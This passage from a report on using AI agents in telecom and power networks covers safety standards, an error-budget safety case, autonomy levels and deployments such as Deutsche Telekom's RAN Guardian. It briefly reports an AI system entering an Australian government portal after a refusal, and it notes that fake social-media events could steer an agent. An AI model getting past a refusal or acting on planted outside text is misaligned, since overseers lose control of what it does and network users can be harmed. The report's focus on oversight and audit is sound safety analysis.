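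TR 5469 is only informative. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing a successor, the three-part technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the original proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, it is needed because existing standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a project in May 2026. Part 2 provides guidance, and its scope in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* repeats the three cases. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records that the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage with further steps before publication, so an operator can't yet claim compliance with a finished specification.

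### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, wrote in guidance for operational technology that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their two main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. Staff who act on such information could create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or halt production. The agencies also warn that AI can link actions more tightly, so that one failure leads to others.

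The guidance gives no failure rates to support this advice, but the burden of proof is on those who want to use a language model, and nobody has published evidence that one meets even SIL 1. The wording "almost certainly" means the advice could change if such evidence appears.

The advice is also narrower than it sounds, because the agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety. Their main example of acceptable use is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and recommends maintenance. Such a system needs only read access to the equipment's data, and its recommendations can go through the company's usual process for approving changes. The guidance does not forbid active control, but calls for caution, safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene.

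Before choosing AI, a company should ask whether an established technology would do the job. If it chooses AI, CISA recommends testing on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then in the live system. The control network should send data to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. The company should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity and set the performance level at which control returns to a non-AI system.

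The document is not legally binding, and it states that following it is voluntary. After an accident, a regulator or court might still ask why a company had ignored it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, creates legal duties. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure here includes public telecommunications networks. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends mainly on what counts as a safety component.

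The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The recitals, which explain the law but do not override it, describe a narrower group: systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitors and data-centre fire-alarm controls. Some network agents therefore meet the Act's definition but do not fit the description in the recitals.

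| Agent | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Drafts settings for an engineer to check | Probably not |
| Balances load between cells, with no way to block emergency calls | Probably not |
| Detects failed emergency-call routes and replaces them | Probably |
| Controls the routing of all calls | Unclear: its failure endangers callers, but the network can't work without routing |

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. An operator that builds an agent on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name can become the provider. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, so even a high-risk agent would not necessarily need an outside assessment. For trains and aircraft, the Act leaves most of the detailed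 requirements to the laws of those sectors.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to as late as 2 December 2027. An operator should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act. Testing its agent may take a year or more, so it would be sensible to design the logs and oversight now.

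### Power-grid rules

In North America, NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Several would restrict a language model in a control room, although they weren't written with language models in mind. NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose loss or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. A model that could open circuit breakers would easily meet this test, but one that drafts next month's maintenance plan probably would not.

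The standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record which software versions their more important systems run, authorise changes to that record and check afterwards that security controls still work. At the most critical control centres, utilities must generally also test such changes before making them. A supplier that updated a hosted model without notice could therefore put a utility in breach. PER-003 requires utilities to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, so an agent can advise these people but can't replace them.

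These standards deal with security and responsibility more than with the quality of decisions. A utility could comply with all of them and still use an agent that often gives bad advice.

### Networks without certification

Most telecommunications control software has never needed functional-safety certification. Mobile operators buy equipment that follows 3GPP's specifications, works with their other equipment and meets security requirements. An operator could let an agent adjust handovers without a functional-safety assessor's approval. The inability of language models to meet IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, is therefore a weak objection to using them for this work. But without certification, no independent assessor checks whether the operator is too optimistic about the agent.

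Even railways that send signalling messages by radio don't usually require a SIL for the radio network. The signalling computers at each end treat the network as untrustworthy. They add a time or sequence check and a security code to each message, reject messages that are late or altered, and stop the train if valid messages cease for too long. An agent that misconfigured the radio network could delay trains, but these checks should prevent it from sending one onto an occupied track. Here a conventional safety function guards AI-controlled equipment. It depends on stopping being safe for a train, so it can't be copied for emergency calls, which have no equivalent safe state.

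### A safety case for the running example

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A mobile operator can write one even if nobody requires it, but must first decide what "safe enough" means. ISO/IEC mention GAMAB, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. To apply it, the operator would need to know how often its staff and scripts make harmful changes. The error budget is easier to use because it doesn't require that information.

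Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, but only to the handover settings between one pair of cells at a time, in a network of 10,000 equal cells. A harmful change can then cut off 0.02% of customers, again for 30 minutes. If the agent may use a tenth of the five-nines budget, or 0.526 minutes a year:

p = 0.526 ÷ (365,000 × 30 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.00024

The agent's limit is about 24 harmful changes per 100,000, or 88 a year, even if no verifier stops any of them. The main claim of the safety case, which depends on several others, is that the agent stays within this limit and doesn't put emergency calls at unacceptable risk.

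| Claim | Evidence the operator would need | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only handover settings, within fixed limits | Tests and proofs of the program that enforces its permissions | Obtainable with established methods |
| A harmful change affects no more than two cells | Simulations and field trials at busy times | **Lacks evidence**, especially for many changes in one area |
| At most 24 changes in 100,000 are harmful | A trial in shadow operation, then in a small live area | **Lacks evidence** |
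| Repeated changes don't make the network unstable | Live trials with realistic delays | **Lacks evidence** |
| The operator restores service within 30 minutes | Repeated drills that include phones reconnecting | Obtainable |
| Tested fallback settings can carry peak traffic | Load tests with the agent disconnected | Obtainable |
| The risk to emergency calls is acceptable | Test calls from affected cells, and trials of calls moving to other networks | **Lacks evidence** |
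| The agent stays as it was during the tests | A pinned model, controlled prompts and daily replays | Partly obtainable, since the network also changes |

The tolerable rate depends most on the claim about two cells. If a bad setting overloaded neighbouring cells and the outage spread to 1% of customers, the tolerable rate would be 50 times lower. A program can easily limit which settings the agent changes, but that doesn't limit which cells the phones connect to afterwards.

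If the agent's changes are independent, about 12,500 without a harmful one would support the claim about harmful changes with 95% confidence, and the agent makes that many in 13 days. But if the changes came in groups of 50 under nearly identical conditions, the trial would need 625,000 changes, which would take 1.7 years.

Emergency calls need a separate argument because they are too rare to show up in the average. If the network has 10 million customers, 88 outages of this size would coincide with about seven emergency calls a year. The operator might have to tighten the limit on harmful changes, or keep the agent from changing cells where no other signal is available.

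The operator should ask people who didn't build the agent to look for flaws in the case, and should reopen the case whenever the model, the prompt, the agent's permissions or the network's equipment changes. Until the operator has the missing evidence, it can run the agent in shadow mode, where the agent's decisions aren't applied to the network, and then let it control only, say, 100 cells with good coverage from their neighbours. Even if all those cells failed, about 1% of customers would lose their usual connection.

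## What operators run in live networks

Some operators have moved beyond shadow operation and let agents change settings in live networks. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which uses Google's Gemini models, has made such changes in Germany since November 2025. Such systems are still uncommon. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) introduces a panel on why an industry index found so few genuinely agentic systems in production. *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (Analysys Mason, 2026) reports that many operators have trials that look compelling in controlled environments but can't progress to live ones.

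### Autonomy levels

Operators usually describe their progress on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines six levels. The last column below applies each level to a cell that overloads during a street festival.

| Level | What the software does | The overloaded cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | An engineer sees the overload, chooses a remedy and applies it |
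| 1, assisted | Runs one repetitive subtask that staff have set up | An engineer starts a script that moves phones to other cells |
| 2, partial | Closes the loop for specific equipment, by fixed rules | A rule moves phones whenever load passes 80% |
| 3, conditional | Adjusts itself to changing conditions in some parts of the network | The software changes the 80% threshold as conditions change |
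| 4, high | Predicts problems and decides what to do, across several parts of the network | The software expects the overload and prepares the cells and their links |
| 5, full | Closes the loop for all services and parts of the network | The software also decides what service the festival needs |

At Level 4, software observes, analyses, decides and acts, while people still help to set the goals, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). The level applies to one scenario, such as fault management in the radio network, so an operator can reach Level 4 there while staff do most other work by hand.

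Certified evaluators score a scenario with TM Forum's evaluation tool, and TM Forum can then audit and validate the score, a service it announced in *DTW Ignite* (2025). Telecoms Tech News reported that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, but only 21% of operators in a TM Forum survey were at Level 3 or above overall. NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, puts today's automation at Levels 2 to 3 in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026).

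The autonomy level measures how much of the work software does, not how often the software is wrong, so a score of 4.0 can't be converted into a rate of harmful changes. A system can also reach Level 4 without a language model, because TM Forum's definition requires predictive analysis or similar AI, which older machine learning can supply. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports that the first Level 4 certificate went to a system that predicts and manages the energy use of cells at the Danish operator TDC NET. The system had been live since May 2024 and reduced the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network it covered.

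The deployments below differ in how much they let the AI do.

| Operator and task | Role of the AI | What it changes without approval | Language model? | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, large events | Acts | Resources and settings of cells near the event | Yes | Operator |
| NBN Co, weather interference | Acts | Settings that protect data rates, in the standard flow | Not specified | Operator and supplier |
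| BT, fault diagnosis | Reads and proposes | Trouble tickets, but not the network at first | Yes, after older machine learning finds anomalies | Case study of BT's work with AWS |
| China Mobile, alarms | Reads and proposes | No network settings described | Only for harder tasks | Supplier |

### Agents that act alone

Geelen, speaking for Deutsche Telekom at the launch, said RAN Guardian works in three steps. The first agent searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates their size and location. The second compares the expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors those antennas during the event and recommends measures if they are heavily loaded. The third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating resources, and records the result.

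*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the system triggered more than 100 actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During Carnival in February 2026, it identified about 130 events, served by 611 mobile sites. Only five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted those.

Deutsche Telekom also reports that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours, a reduction of more than 95%. At the launch three months earlier, it had reported a fall from roughly an hour to a few minutes. The company did not explain in either announcement how it measured the old time, or say whether customers had fewer dropped calls. It could measure both by having the agent handle a random half of similar events and using its existing methods for the rest.

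RAN Guardian takes about 100 actions a month, or roughly three a day, compared with 1,000 a day in the running example, which makes it much easier to trust. If each harmful action again cut off 1% of customers for 30 minutes, the whole five-nines budget would still allow 17 or 18 harmful actions a year, but these would now be about 1.5% of the total. Around 200 actions without harm, or two months of operation, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the harmful share is within that limit. The announcements don't report how many of its actions helped, did nothing or did harm.

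The language model probably adds most in the first step, because posts about a village parade vary widely and a conventional program would struggle to extract a date, place and crowd size from them. Once those details are in a table, ordinary software could predict the load and adjust the cells. Reading social media also exposes the agent to text from outsiders, who could advertise a parade that doesn't exist. Deutsche Telekom says the agent automatically verifies the information it gathers.

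The company protects its network mainly by limiting what the agent can do. Its network strategy chief, Ahmed Hafez, said in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) that the agent chooses from a finite list of safe actions. It logs its actions and their results, and staff monitor the results and can stop it at any point. An invented parade could then at worst trigger a permitted action in the wrong place. But an action that is safe on its own can be harmful in combination with others. Lending a cell's capacity to a festival is harmless until there is an emergency in the area that cell serves, so the list should also specify when each action is allowed.

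*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company was extending its agents from the radio network to the rest of its network, while keeping human approval for critical changes. Deutsche Telekom had already presented MINDR, a group of Gemini-based agents that diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks, with first production releases planned for 2026. Keeping human approval makes sense because a mistake in the core can affect every customer, but it won't help if someone rates a dangerous change as routine, as happened at Rogers and Optus.

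NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, has given an agent similar freedom in its fixed wireless service for 800,000 homes and businesses. In certain weather, the atmosphere bends radio signals so that they interfere with reception. According to Ericsson (2026), the supplier, the agent turns a service goal into tasks, predicts the drop in data rates, finds the cause, and applies a fix that it can reverse automatically. TM Forum validated this scenario at Level 4.0, with the highest mark in all eight areas it assessed.

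That validation covers how the system works, but the announcement gives no figure for how much customers gained. People are still responsible for anything outside what Ericsson calls the "standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News suggests asking how often such cases arise and who is on duty when they do. It also cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed human reviewers from exception handling.

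A power company in North America would have less freedom to copy these arrangements, because of NERC's rule on certified control-room staff.

### Agents that diagnose faults

BT's network changes even more often than the one in the running example. The British operator makes 11,000 changes to its network a week, or almost 1,600 a day, according to ZenML's *Autonomous Network Operations Using Agentic AI* (2025), a case study of its work with AWS. BT was making these changes before any agent could be trusted with them. Under the same assumptions about outages, BT could tolerate one harmful change in about 33,000. ZenML notes that even a small edit to a directory record can cause failures elsewhere.

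When something fails in BT's network, its agents look for the cause. Each agent covers one group of closely connected equipment. Suppose a damaged transport link sets off alarms at 40 base stations. The agents retrieve a map of the connections and use ordinary graph algorithms to find which alarms belong together. They then search manuals and past incident reports, compare findings with the agents for neighbouring groups, and propose that the link is the cause. Another part of the system works out which customers are affected.

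Older rules for grouping alarms needed constant maintenance as the network changed, and conventional machine learning had too few examples of rare faults. A language model can use a written account of a fault that happened only once, so there is a strong case for using one here. But the system that detects unusual measurements in BT's radio network uses conventional machine learning, trained on data from similar cells. If BT finds faults sooner, the reason may be that system rather than a language model.

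Staff review the agents' recommendations before anyone applies them, and BT plans to relax this review as the results prove reliable. ZenML describes the current system as Level 4. Under TM Forum's definition, Level 4 software makes and carries out the decisions, so a system that waits for approval is closer to Level 3. ZenML's summary lists early benefits, such as lower costs and faster identification of affected customers, but gives no measurements.

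In November 2024, CCS Insight's *Agentic AI Is Starting to Improve Telecom Network Stability and Efficiency* reported that China Mobile's maintenance unit gave about 80% of tasks to small, specialised models and used a large one, with tens of billions of parameters, only for tasks the small ones couldn't handle. The large model comes from Huawei, which also sells an agent that groups alarms, diagnoses the fault and suggests a solution.

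Huawei reports that this agent can handle 90% of alarms with 90% accuracy and cut the analysis from 90 minutes to 10. Out of 1,000 alarms, it would diagnose 810 correctly and 90 wrongly, and leave 100 to staff. Its diagnoses are useful to a technician who checks them before repairing anything. If the agent made the repairs itself, 90 wrong diagnoses would be far too many. These are the supplier's own figures, and newer models may do better.

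### Older automation and Elisa's 80%

The Finnish operator Elisa attributes a fall of over 80% in network incidents to AI automation (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). AI automation can include scripts, conventional machine learning and language models, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of language models alone. For example, if scripts had cut incidents from 100 to 30 and a language model then cut them to 20, the total reduction would be 80%, but the language model would have prevented only ten of the 80 incidents.

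Deutsche Telekom uses older kinds of AI alongside its agents. TelecomTV reported that it had 150 uses for predictive AI by 2025. Anyone who compared its present network with one run by hand would wrongly credit language models with any gains from those older tools.

Incident counts also leave out the size of each incident. In the earlier example of 100 outages, 99 were small and one cut off 90% of customers for five hours. Preventing 80 of the small ones would reduce the number of incidents by 80% but total downtime by only 0.3%. Another operator could judge whether Elisa's method would help it meet five nines only if it knew the starting year, the definition of an incident, and the user minutes lost before and after each new tool was introduced.

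### Incidents caused by agents

Public records are a poor guide to how often agents disrupt networks. ENISA's statistics have no separate category for agents among the main causes. If an agent proposes a bad routing filter and an engineer approves it, the operator may well report human error. If the agent applies the same filter without approval, the operator may report a system failure. American outage reports are presumed confidential, and a fault in a few cells usually falls below the reporting thresholds.

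Operators may not always be able to tell which agent caused an incident. Where several agents share one account, the log shows that the account changed a setting but not which agent did it. The NGMN alliance explains in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that agents need their own identities so that investigators can trace an incident to the agent responsible. The alliance doesn't know how widely operators have introduced these identities.

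Suppose 17 operators each ran an agent at RAN Guardian's early pace, and one change in 1,000 did harm. They would make about 20,000 changes a year, about 20 of them harmful. If each harmful change affected only a cell or two, probably nobody outside the companies would hear of it. A lack of reports is therefore compatible with an error rate about 20 times the limit in the running example. It is better evidence against frequent nationwide failures, which are hard to hide, but operators have mostly kept agents away from changes that could cause such failures.

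A publicised incident proves that a failure can happen, but doesn't show how often. For example, an AI system entered an Australian government portal after a refusal, but there is no accompanying count of similar requests. That incident also did not cause a network outage.

### Proving that an agent stayed within its limits

TM Forum has made addressing this lack of evidence a priority. Pearce reported in November 2026 that it wants trust in agents to rest on proof, because operators need to know what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within the boundaries they set. The forum's Trustworthy AI initiative aims to replace checklists with evidence-based verification, according to TeleSemana's *Misión de IA confiable de TM Forum*.

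One of its projects, described in TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy*, gives each agent an identity and a set of permissions. Software blocks any action outside those permissions before it affects the live network, and keeps evidence of critical actions. For RAN Guardian, that evidence might include which agent adjusted a cell, the rule that allowed the change, the load at the time, and the old and new settings.

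Records are harder to keep when agents from different suppliers work together. Suppose one agent diagnoses a broken link and passes the repair to another without mentioning that emergency calls depend on the backup route. The second agent's log would show a permitted change that matched its instructions. An investigator would need both logs and the message between the agents to find the mistake. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* acknowledges that no consistent evidence trail survives such a handover, and that there is "no common way to prove that a decision was made correctly". Agent Fabric, a project shown in June 2026, is meant to supply a standard way to coordinate and audit agents.

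These projects can establish that an agent had permission to act, which is easier than establishing that its action was right. An agent allowed to move phones between two cells can stay within its limits and still overload one of them. TM Forum's *ANL4 deployment at scale is limited until it can be trusted* describes another project that covers the accuracy of decisions as well as guardrails. The most useful addition would be to link each recorded action to the service customers received over the next hour, including test calls to emergency numbers. Operators could then publish the number of harmful actions alongside the total number of actions. None of the announcements about these deployments gives both figures.
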